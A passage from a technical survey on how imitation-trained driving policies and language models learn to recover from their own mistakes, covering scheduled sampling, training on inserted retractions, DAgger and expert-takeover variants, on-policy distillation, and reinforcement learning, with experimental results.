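With teacher forcing, q is 1 and the model always writes "New York". If q is 0.5, the best model writes "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. If q is 0, the second word no longer depends on the first. In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015), Ferenc Huszár proved the general result that the objective is *inconsistent*, which means that minimising it does not recover the distribution of the training text, even with unlimited data and a perfect model.

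Scheduled sampling changes the model's input but keeps the original label. An engineer training a driving network would make the same mistake by shifting a camera image to one side and keeping the driver's original steering angle. On a straight road, the network would learn to keep driving straight when it was off centre.

Scheduled sampling still improved results in the original experiments, which included image captioning and speech recognition. In these tasks the image or audio largely determines the correct words, so the original next word may often remain a reasonable target after a wrong one. This is much less likely in a long argument or a computer program, where the right continuation depends on what the mistake was.

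### Wrong steps followed by retractions

Training text has to contain the correction as well as the mistake if it is to teach recovery. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with school-style mathematics problems generated by a program. Each problem describes how several quantities depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in different rooms, and the solution calculates them one at a time. All the arithmetic is on whole numbers below 23, so almost all the difficulty is in ordering the steps. The most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the quantities it depends on are known.

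The researchers first examined models trained only on correct solutions. Using a model's internal activity, a simple classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity was ready to calculate. When the model had just begun a wrong step, the classifier detected the error about 60% of the time. The researchers then had a program delete any step the classifier flagged and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy more than beam search did, but it relied on chance to produce a better step.

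They then trained new models from scratch on solutions with inserted errors. A program added a wrong step, followed immediately by a retraction, before some of the correct steps. These models solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text, and did much better than deleting and retrying. Within a reasonable range, accuracy rose with the share of inserted errors, even when about half the steps had one. Because the errors made each solution longer, models trained on more errors had trained on fewer problems.

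### Whether the model learns the mistake

Ye and colleagues found that training on wrong steps hardly taught the models to write them. Even after training with errors at half the steps, the models usually wrote correct solutions and retracted a step only when they made a mistake, which was rare. Masking the wrong steps, so that the model received them as input without learning to predict them, was unnecessary.

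This seems to contradict the experience with driving, where copying the disturbed actions ruined the policy. The type of output may explain part of the difference. A policy trained on squared error to output a single steering angle averages its labels, as in the pothole example, while a language model can assign each continuation its own probability. Suppose a program inserts an error half the time, choosing at random from 20 wrong steps. The correct step then has a probability of 50% and each wrong one 2.5%, so a model that learns these probabilities and always picks the most probable step writes the correct one.

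The same arithmetic suggests that masking would matter if a program sampled from those probabilities, because it would then write a wrong step half the time, just as in the training text. Masking could also matter if the inserted errors were all alike, because one particular wrong step could become as probable as the right one. Real mistakes in long agent runs are often repetitive, and they can have consequences that a retraction does not undo. The developers of GLM-5 left the mistakes in recorded runs out of the loss, a sensible precaution there even if the mathematics models did not need it.

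### Pretraining or fine-tuning

The timing of the training on retractions made a large difference. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned a small number of added parameters on text with retractions. Its accuracy did not improve significantly, with or without masking. Fine-tuning all the parameters did improve accuracy, given enough examples, but this was close to a second round of pretraining. Teaching the model to detect errors, by contrast, required only a very small change to it. Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should include text with retractions in pretraining.

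Tsui's 2025 experiment appears to conflict with this, because fine-tuning on a few thousand reasoning traces removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot. But Llama was pretrained on a large amount of web text, which contains some corrections, while the pretraining data for Ye and colleagues' model contained none. Fine-tuning may therefore be enough to bring out a habit of correcting mistakes when the pretraining data included examples of it, but not enough to create the habit from nothing. If so, the conclusion about pretraining matters less for a model trained on web text than for one trained on carefully cleaned solutions.

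Later work also suggests that a model may benefit from such text for reasons other than learning to correct itself. In 2025, Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on traces with more checking raised accuracy mostly by improving the first answer. Inserted errors could similarly improve the first answer by showing a model which plausible but wrong steps to avoid.

### Where the correction comes from

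Examples of recovery are easy to create for lane keeping because two numbers, the car's offset in its lane and its heading, describe most of what can go wrong. An engineer can cover the range of likely deviations and calculate the right steering for each. There is no comparable list of the ways an essay, a proof or a computer program can go wrong, or formula for the right next sentence.

Developers can get around the lack of a formula by damaging a correct text and using the original as the correction. Ye and colleagues tried a very simple version, in which a program inserted a random later step of the solution too early, retracted it, and continued with the proper step. This required no understanding of the problem. Some of the inserted steps were not errors, because parts of a solution can come in a different order. The method was still nearly as effective as inserting carefully constructed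 mistakes.

The artificial mistakes probably worked so well because they matched the models' own most common mistake, which was calculating something too early. In other kinds of text, invented errors may differ from real ones. A program can easily misspell a name or change a number, but a model is more likely to misread the question or rely on something plausible but false. In Tsui's tests, small models corrected far fewer of their own errors than of planted ones, even when both were presented as the user's.

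Artificial mistakes can also contain a clue that they are artificial, like the smears in ALVINN's images. If another model writes all the wrong steps, they may differ slightly in style from the rest of the text, and the model being trained could learn to retract anything in that style. It would then do well on held-out examples made in the same way but poorly on its own mistakes. Pomerleau discovered the smears because the network had to drive on real roads. The equivalent test for a language model is to measure how often it corrects errors that it makes on its own, without intervention.

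The alternative is to collect the learner's own mistakes, much as DART fits its noise to the learner's errors. These are realistic by definition, but someone has to find each mistake and write the correction. Ye and colleagues decided against using GPT-4 for this in 2024. In one of their examples, GPT-4o could still answer that its solution was correct when the prompt identified the wrong line. Current models are much better at this, but the corrections still have to be very reliable, because mistakes are rare compared with correct steps.

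Suppose a model checks 1,000 steps, of which 30 are wrong. It catches 27 of these but also "corrects" 2% of the 970 correct steps, or about 19. Roughly four in ten of its corrections would then teach the learner to replace a right step with a wrong one. A program that inserts the errors itself does not have this problem, because it can record where it put them.

Where automatic checks exist, they can filter out many of the bad corrections. A developer can run the tests on a repaired program or put a repaired proof through a proof checker, and keep only the corrections that pass. But a failed test does not show what the repair should be, and most writing has no such test. In those cases, a person or a stronger model has to look at what the learner wrote and decide how to continue from there.

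## Asking an expert what to do in states the learner reaches

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the best-known method for collecting corrections to a learner's real mistakes. The learner acts, and an expert gives the right action for every state the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011 with experiments on video games, and researchers have since adapted it to cars and language-model agents. It needs no formula for the correction, but an expert must be able to respond throughout training.

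### The DAgger algorithm

Training proceeds in rounds. In round i:

1. The expert and the learner share control of a run. At each step the expert's action takes effect with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner's does.
2. The expert gives the action it would take in every state the run visits, including those where the learner was in control.
3. The engineer adds these pairs of states and expert actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
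4. The learner trains on the whole collection, which produces the policy for the next round.

At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. β usually starts at 1, so the first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. After that, β can shrink gradually or drop straight to 0. The theory requires only that its average over the rounds approaches 0.

Each new policy reaches different states, so the learner faces a different prediction problem in every round. Ross and colleagues use a result from the theory of online learning, which covers problems that change in this way. If the learner trains on everything collected so far, then:

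Average loss of the policies, each on its own states ≤ average loss of the best single policy on all those states + γ

As the number of rounds grows, γ shrinks towards 0. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so it has a low loss on the states it reaches itself. The bound for on-policy training, με′T, depends on this error rate.

The guarantee is weak if no available policy can copy the expert in all the states collected, because the right-hand side then stays large however many rounds there are. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which a linear controller can have but a neural network generally does not.

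### Fifteen laps of a racing game

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. The learner was a linear controller that steered from 25-by-19-pixel images, updating five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

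After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 rounds it never did. Those 15 laps took about 50 minutes. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were very similar and did not show how to recover. With an earlier method, which chooses at random between policies from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A cloned policy that ended up right against an obstacle had no example of how to get past it, and often stayed there. DAgger collected such examples. Its average distance was slightly higher when β halved each round (3,030) than when the learner took full control after the first round (2,980). Ross and colleagues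 suggest that a learner in full control fills the dataset with nearly identical images of Mario stuck in one place, whereas occasional expert actions free him and lead to more varied states.

The third test was closer to text generation. The learner read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help identify the next letter. It identified 83.6% of letters correctly after training with the true previous letter, and 85.5% after DAgger. Labels were easy to obtain because the image determines the right letter even after a wrong guess. In free text, the right continuation depends on what the learner has just written, so the expert has to read that text before supplying one.

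### Why people label badly without control

In the racing game, the person's joystick had no effect on the kart after the first round. The labels were good enough there, but the arrangement is awkward in a real car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds and adjusting. A driver whose steering has no effect doesn't get this feedback. If the car keeps turning left while the driver steers right, the driver may turn the wheel further and further, and the recording then contains an exaggerated correction.

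Sharing control at random does not solve this. If the driver's steering takes effect only some of the time, the wheel seems to respond with a delay, and the driver changes their behaviour to compensate. Aircraft pilots can set off growing oscillations by overcorrecting in this way. Switching control between two policies can also cause instability, even if each policy is stable on its own.

Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that labelling every state is also tiring. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022), people act partly from memory, so they may respond differently when they meet the same state twice.

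### Letting the expert take over

Takeover methods give the expert full control for a stretch of driving and collect labels only during that time. The learner has already made the mistake, so the expert does not have to swerve on purpose, as Pomerleau's driver would have had to.

In Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger, a second network called the *safety policy* determines when the expert takes over. It is trained to predict whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. If it predicts a larger difference, the expert drives and provides labels. Otherwise the learner drives and the expert does nothing. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that it classed roughly a fifth of the initial examples as unsafe.

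They tested the method in a racing simulator with other cars on the road. For ordinary DAgger, they collected up to 390,000 examples per round and trained on 30,000 or 10,000 chosen at random. SafeDAgger trained on the same numbers, but the safety policy chose the examples. It improved faster and drove three test tracks without fault after three rounds, so the choice of states mattered as well as their number. However, the expert was a program with exact knowledge of the road and the other cars, so the experiment does not show whether human takeovers produce better labels. The threshold also depends only on steering, so a learner that steers correctly but fails to brake would count as safe.

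In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until a human driver judges the situation unsafe. The human then takes the wheel, brings the car back to a safe position and presses a button to return control. Kelly and colleagues compared this method with DAgger and behaviour cloning on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. All three methods started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds.

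In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay had begun to spoil the driver's labels. They also tested a real car with simulated obstacles.

| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
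| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These counts are too small to show whether DAgger or HG-DAgger performs better, and Kelly and colleagues treat them only as a reason for further tests. HG-DAgger also provides no labels for deviations that the driver tolerates. If the driver steps in only when the car is half a metre off course, the learner gets examples of returning from there, but none that start from a smaller error it made.

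### The learner starts and the expert finishes

A language model acting as the expert can write the next command from the history of an agent's run. Unlike a human driver, it does not get tired or need to feel the controls. But a single command is hard to check, because a software agent's tests apply to the finished repair.

Lauffer and colleagues, who had measured how far coding agents drift from their expert, therefore had the expert finish tasks that the learner had started. A program switched from the learner to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. It rewrote the history in the expert's usual format, without indicating that another model had produced it. In one run, the learner searched for a bug for 29 turns without finding it, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix. The researchers kept only runs that passed all the tests, and they masked the learner's turns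 so that training would copy only the expert's.

The larger learner was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on 2,000 runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the learner's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 ordinary expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 ordinary ones | 39.0% |
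| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 ordinary ones | 40.0% |
| Takeover data without masking | 31.8% |
| Takeover data without the filter for repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The model trained on the best mixture solved 20 more of the 500 problems than the model trained on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations, even though the mixture contained slightly fewer runs.

Nearly all the benefit disappeared without masking, when the learner also trained on its own turns, including the unproductive ones before the expert stepped in. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that mathematics models did not need masking. The difference may be that agents' mistakes are more repetitive. The value of masking also depends on the model, since a 7-billion-parameter learner solved 17% of the problems on a related benchmark with or without it.

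The filter removed runs that repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. These were only 3.63% of the larger learner's runs, and all of them had passed the tests, since an agent can loop for a long time and still solve an easy problem. Keeping them lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so even a small amount of bad behaviour in successful runs can harm imitation.

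Lauffer and colleagues also varied when the expert took over. Learners trained on takeovers in turns 0–6 solved 31.0% of the problems, those trained on turns 7–15 solved 32.4%, and those trained on turns 16–30 solved 32.6%. Some improvement is plausible because later takeovers start from states further along the learner's own path, but the last two figures differ by a single problem.

DAgger's guarantee does not apply to this method. The expert controls each run after the takeover, so the expert rather than the learner produces many of the states. Also, as the learner improves, the first halves of the recorded runs no longer match what it would do. Collecting new runs after each round of training would reduce this mismatch.

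### Mixing turn by turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) kept closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the expert's or the learner's command was chosen at random to take effect, and the expert's was chosen less often as training proceeded. The expert wrote a command for every turn, and the learner trained on these commands. The expert was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the learners had 4 and 8 billion. In the version with a single takeover, the expert also labelled every turn, including the learner's.

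| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on successful expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The percentages are of 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, because the other 34 did not run on the researchers' system. The scores compare training methods on small models and do not show what the best current agents can do. Turn-by-turn mixing solved about 18 more problems than on-policy distillation with the smaller learner and about 17 more with the larger one. It solved about a dozen more than the single takeover with each learner. The methods rank in the same order for both learners, which makes the ranking more credible than either comparison alone.

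To check whether mixing reduced covariate shift, Li and colleagues let the 4B learner work on 100 problems alone and compared its token probabilities with the expert's in the same contexts. They used the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/o) over tokens that the learner would choose, where p is the learner's probability and o the expert's. This measures how closely the two models agree on the next token in the contexts the learner reaches. It does not directly penalise the learner for taking a different route, unlike the distance between whole histories used earlier to measure drift.

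With fine-tuning on expert runs, the divergence between the learner and the expert in the learner's own runs fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With turn-by-turn mixing, it also fell to about 0.10 but stayed there.

Claude Opus 4.7 then sorted the 4B learner's failures into categories. Converting its percentages into numbers of problems gives a clearer picture of the change from ordinary fine-tuning to turn-by-turn mixing:

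| Outcome | Fine-tuning on expert runs | Turn-by-turn mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 107 | 127 |
| Syntax or runtime error | 71 | 52 |
| Edited the wrong file | 83 | 65 |
| Wrong solution | 194 | 212 |

The learner made fewer errors that an agent can notice and fix by running the code or searching further, but it did not produce fewer wrong solutions. It may have learned to work more carefully but still lacked the skill to solve the harder problems.

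Li and colleagues also report that 44.3% of the runs in which the distilled agent submitted nothing ended in a loop, compared with 22.7% for mixing. But these agents submitted a solution on about 98% of problems, so each percentage describes only two or three runs, which is too few to show much about loops.

### On-policy distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe on-policy distillation, in which the expert scores text that the learner wrote, as imitation learning with an interactive expert. They credit the idea to DAgger's line of work. In its common form, training minimises the reverse divergence:

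Σₜ E[ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) − log o(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ], where the tokens w come from the learner's own text

Unlike in scheduled sampling, the target comes from an expert that has read what the learner wrote, which avoids rewarding "New Angeles".

The reverse divergence penalises the learner for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the expert. The learner does not have to reproduce everything the expert might write. If the expert solves a problem by two methods equally often, a small learner can use just one of them. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice of divergence depends on the task, and that the reverse form makes outputs less varied.

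The teacher had 3 billion parameters, and the learners had 77 to 800 million. Compared with older distillation methods, the average improvement over the initial learner was 2.1 times as large for summarization, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training methods to three ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and learning only who won. Imitating an expert is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner faces. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves.

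This feedback can greatly reduce the computing time that training takes. The article cites results from the developers of Qwen3, whose model scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines raised a similar model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with the method.

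One of Thinking Machines' examples also shows a limit. The learner treated a question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, but the answer is none, because they melt. The expert gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, so training discouraged them. But the expert did not penalize the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

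The expert therefore predicted how a flawed solution would continue instead of correcting it. This kind of feedback can teach the learner to avoid the first error without teaching it to recover afterwards.

### Weak learners and long texts

On-policy distillation works poorly if the learner starts out too weak, which is called the *cold-start* problem. The expert can comment only on what the learner writes, and a weak learner's runs soon reach dead ends. Suppose a learner makes a mistake it can't recover from on 10% of its turns. Only 12% of its runs are still on track after 20 turns, so the expert seldom labels the later stages of a promising run. If a faultless expert acts on half the turns, the share rises to 36%, and if it acts on 80% of them, to 67%.

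The results of Li and colleagues fit this explanation. After 3,000 training samples, the 4B learner solved 20% of a 100-problem subset with turn-by-turn mixing and 13% with on-policy distillation. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by fine-tuning the learner on examples first, as does Thinking Machines. Fine-tuning also gives the learner some chance of producing the right tokens, since on-policy distillation cannot reinforce a token that the learner never tries. Turn-by-turn mixing is also easier to use with closed models because it needs only the expert's text, while distillation needs token probabilities, which providers of these models often do not supply.

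Even a good expert may become less useful as the learner's text gets longer. In *Less is More*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had an expert, Qwen3-1.7B, continue solutions begun by a learner, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Working alone, the expert solved 65.30% of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 62.70% after 100 tokens from the learner and 51.75% after 300, barely more than the learner's own 50.95%.

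In the earlier bound, μ is small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, and this expert often could not. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the learner on only the first 100 tokens of each answer. It reached 65.85%, compared with 62.35% when trained on whole answers, and each training step took about a twenty-fourth of the time. Its divergence from the expert also fell by 30–40% on the later tokens, which it had not trained on. Early tokens often set out the plan for a solution, so improving them can improve the rest. However, training on whole answers did slightly better when the researchers updated all of this learner's parameters.

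*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline over much longer texts. Results improved as the maximum length of the training texts rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000. The expert's confidence fell as the learner's text grew, but stayed much higher on text the expert had written. When an expert spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, its feedback hardly distinguishes good choices from bad ones.

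Liu and colleagues added a reward for tokens that make the expert's predictions of what comes next more confident. A 7-billion-parameter learner trained this way scored an average of 2.57 points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation. But repetitive text is easy to predict, so this reward could in principle encourage the learner to repeat itself.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Lauffer and colleagues, who found that late takeovers were at least as useful as early ones. Their expert could run tests to find errors, and it contributed to the training data only when it succeeded, whereas the mathematics experts could only read the text. A small difference in size between expert and learner may have contributed to the decline that Zhou and colleagues found, but Liu and colleagues measured the decline with an expert about twenty times as large as its learner.

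### When the learner is already the strongest model

Most of these experiments use a stronger model as the expert, and the developer of the strongest model has none to use. Zhang and Cho note that the quality of the expert limits the quality of the learner, though a learner can sometimes exceed its expert. One of Zhou and colleagues' learners scored 61.3% on a test of calling software functions, while its expert scored 54.0%, perhaps because the learner settled on one of the expert's better habits. But a 32-billion-parameter learner that already outperformed its expert in mathematics gained only about one percentage point, from 77.05% to 78.10%. The researchers reported the best of several saved versions, and that selection alone could produce a gain of that size.

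Lauffer and colleagues suggest that expert behaviour could also come from people, a model that spends more computing time on each answer, or a model that receives hints. A model given more computing time can act as an expert for its own quick answers by producing many attempts and choosing the best, but only if it can tell which is best. Another option is to train specialist models in separate fields and distil them into one general model, as DeepSeek-V4's developers did.

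Giving an ordinary model a hint, such as the correct fix for a bug, can make it an expert, much as access to the game's internal state did for the Mario planner. But the expert then knows something the learner doesn't, as in the example of the prize and the two boxes. An expert that knows which file contains the bug will open it at once. The learner cannot know which file it is, so copying the expert teaches it to guess instead of searching for the right one. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues treat the choice of extra context for a model that teaches itself as an open question.

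### When a person cannot judge the history

Using human experts removes the need for a stronger model. But Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react. A driver can see most of the relevant situation through the windscreen. Someone who takes over from a software agent at turn 40 has to read the commands and replies from the previous 39 turns, and the crucial mistake may be a false assumption at turn 5 that all the later work relies on.

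If a programmer needs five minutes to understand each turn and write a better command, labelling a run of 60 turns takes five hours, and 1,000 runs take 5,000 hours. Taking over once is faster because the programmer reads the history only once, but somebody still has to decide when to step in. SafeDAgger automates that decision with a network trained on the expert's labels. If people overlook a certain kind of mistake, the network will learn to miss it too.

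### When the expert has the same faults

An expert can also fail to correct a mistake because it would have made the same one. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiment with the 7B learner, the expert was an open 32-billion-parameter model, and both models were prone to loops. The filter removed 8.46% of the runs, more than twice the share in the experiment with Claude as the expert. Without the filter, the learner solved 11% of the problems after the extra training, down from 13.3% before.

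Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from on-policy distillation when the learner and the expert belonged to the same model family and generation. They suggest that such models often share training data, or that one has already learned from the other. For example, Qwen3-1.7B solved 69.20% of the mathematics problems before training on whole answers with Qwen3-4B as its expert, and 65.85% afterwards.

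More rounds of DAgger would not remove a fault the learner shares with the expert, because the training loss measures only disagreement between them. If both models misread a question in the same way, the loss on that question is zero. Software tests can expose some of these cases because they don't rely on the expert. However, the repetitive runs that did so much damage had passed every test.

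## Closed-loop training and reinforcement learning

Closed-loop training lets the policy act, usually in a simulator, and adjusts it according to the outcome, so nobody has to supply the right action for each state. An outcome such as a collision or a failed software test can also reveal a mistake that both the learner and its expert would make.

In reinforcement learning, a number called the *reward* measures the outcome, and training makes actions with a high Q(s, a) more likely. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, as in the definition of recoverability, except that the policy rather than the expert chooses the later actions. A manoeuvre that only an expert could complete therefore has a low Q.

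Suppose a car is 30 cm off centre and pointing towards the verge, and the policy steers slightly differently on each attempt. Attempts that bring the car back to the centre of the lane receive more reward than those that end in a ditch, so training makes the policy more likely to steer back. The policy can learn this without a demonstration, but it has to find the recovery by chance at least occasionally, and someone has to define what counts as a good outcome.

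### Imitation with a penalty for crashing

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined reinforcement learning with imitation of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximises a sum of two terms:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ · E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first average is over the policy's own rollouts. R is the reward, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. The second average is over the recordings and is the behaviour-cloning objective with its sign reversed. The weight λ sets the balance between the two averages.

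The reward covers only safety. It is 0 while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the road edge. It falls gradually to −1 when the car touches another vehicle or reaches the edge, and to −2 a metre off the road. The policy has to learn everything else, such as obeying traffic lights, from imitation. Imitation and the reward both guide the policy in familiar states, but it relies mainly on the reward when it is far from the recordings.

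The Waymo researchers tested the policies on ten-second scenes in a simulator. They ranked the scenes by difficulty, using a model that predicted how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash. The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road after training on the hardest 10% of scenes. Progress is the distance covered relative to the recorded drive.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
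|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in the simulator and learns to make its runs resemble the expert's, without a safety reward. The 38% reduction in failures that the paper highlights is relative to this method. Relative to behaviour cloning, the reduction on the hardest scenes is 55%. Closed-loop imitation alone achieved about half of that reduction, so practice in the states its own driving leads to may have helped the policy as much as the safety reward did.

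The combined policy covered only 88% of the recorded distance. The reward did not include progress, and a car that travels less far has fewer chances to hit something, so some of the safety gain may come from cautious driving. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car cover more ground with little loss of safety, while a large one made its driving worse.

### Traffic models that predict motion tokens

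A driving simulator also needs other road users, and some models generate their movements much as a language model generates text. One such model, SMART, has a vocabulary of 2,048 short movements, each lasting half a second. At every step, it assigns a probability to each movement for each road user, based on the map and everyone's recent movements. A program picks one movement per road user, moves them all and repeats.

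These models usually learn by teacher forcing, so they have exposure bias in almost the same form as language models do. But, as in lane keeping, a program can calculate which movement would bring a misplaced car back towards the recorded path.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, use this in a method called CAT-K, short for "closest among top K":

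1. Train the model by behaviour cloning.
2. Start from a recorded scene and let the model run. At each step, take the K movements it considers most probable and carry out the one that ends closest to where the road user really went.
3. From the whole vocabulary, choose as the training target the movement that would bring the road user from its simulated position closest to its next recorded one.
4. Train the model to predict these targets, and repeat from step 2.

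The choice in step 2 avoids the flaw in scheduled sampling. Without it, if the recorded car turned left but the model's car went straight, the target would be a swerve towards the next recorded position in the side street, the driving equivalent of "New Angeles". If the left turn is among the K candidates, the simulated car turns left too. It still makes small errors, and the model learns to correct them.

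The study compared several ways of fine-tuning the same model on 880 scenes. The realism score measures how closely speeds, collisions, road departures and other features match those in the recordings.

| Fine-tuning method | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.7590 |
| Random disturbances of the recorded movements | 0.7556–0.7562 |
| Rollouts sampled from the five most probable movements | 0.6478 |
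| CAT-K with K = 5 | 0.7423 |
| CAT-K with K = 32 | 0.7616 |

Training on ordinary rollouts with recorded targets gave far worse results than no closed-loop training. Data from the learner's own states help only if the targets still make sense in those states.

In Waymo's 2024 traffic simulation challenge, a 7-million-parameter model trained with CAT-K scored 0.7702, ahead of a 102-million-parameter SMART model at 0.7614. Closed-loop training with CAT-K probably contributed about 0.003 of this lead, because behaviour cloning alone brought the small model to 0.7671 after extensive tuning.

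The method also improved a policy that steers a single car. The policy's collision rate fell from 5.7% to 4.2%, or from about 50 scenes to 37. The reported 34% drop in road departures is a difference of about two scenes.

Later methods add reinforcement learning. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SMART-R1, which alternates supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning and scored 0.7858 in the 2025 challenge. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) rewards a pretrained traffic model for rollouts that match real-world data. The training target is therefore still human driving, although the model trains on states produced by its own actions.

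### Self-play

In *self-play*, one policy controls many simulated cars and learns from how they interact. Training requires a reward but no recorded driving. *SPACeR* (2025) credits an earlier system, GigaFlow, with showing that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies. But a policy trained only with copies of itself can develop conventions that human drivers don't follow.

A small amount of imitation can reduce this problem. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) rewarded cars for reaching their goals safely and added a term that kept the policy close to 30 minutes of human driving. Comparable imitation methods use about 2,500 times as much data. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the policies coordinated well with human drives not seen in training.

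*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a policy intended for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, and trained by self-play without human driving data. The paper reports that the policy's cars negotiated intersections in constructed scenarios without colliding, but on standard benchmarks they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They probably learned this reliance because copies of the same policy drove the other cars during training.

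Self-play may matter less than closed-loop practice in general. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained among up to ten copies of itself did about as well as one trained as a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic.

Most of these driving systems still rely on imitation. The Waymo policy uses it for everything except safety, and the motion-token models start with it. *TerraTransfer* (2026) moves further from imitation, with a self-play teacher that used real road maps but no recorded trajectories, goals or traffic. Driving in real traffic was still a goal for the Tartu team in August 2026.

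### Reinforcement learning on a model's own text

Training a language model to solve mathematics problems requires no simulator, because adding a token to the context produces the next state exactly. The model writes a complete answer, and a program checks the result. The model continues its own text during training, so it trains on the contexts it reaches.

The developers of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first trained a version called R1-Zero in this way, without fine-tuning it on demonstrations. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer received an *advantage*:

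Advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

When a right answer contains a mistake and its repair, training reinforces both. But a mistake that usually spoils the answer also appears in many wrong answers, and training on those makes it less likely. The repair appears mostly in right answers, so on balance it becomes more likely. The model can therefore learn to recover from mistakes without anyone marking where they occurred.

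R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

### Why written corrections did not teach self-correction

Developers could instead fine-tune a model on examples of wrong answers followed by corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this before developing their own method, SCoRe. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer 500 mathematics problems, then prompted it to answer again, saying that its solution might contain an error but not whether it did.

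| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
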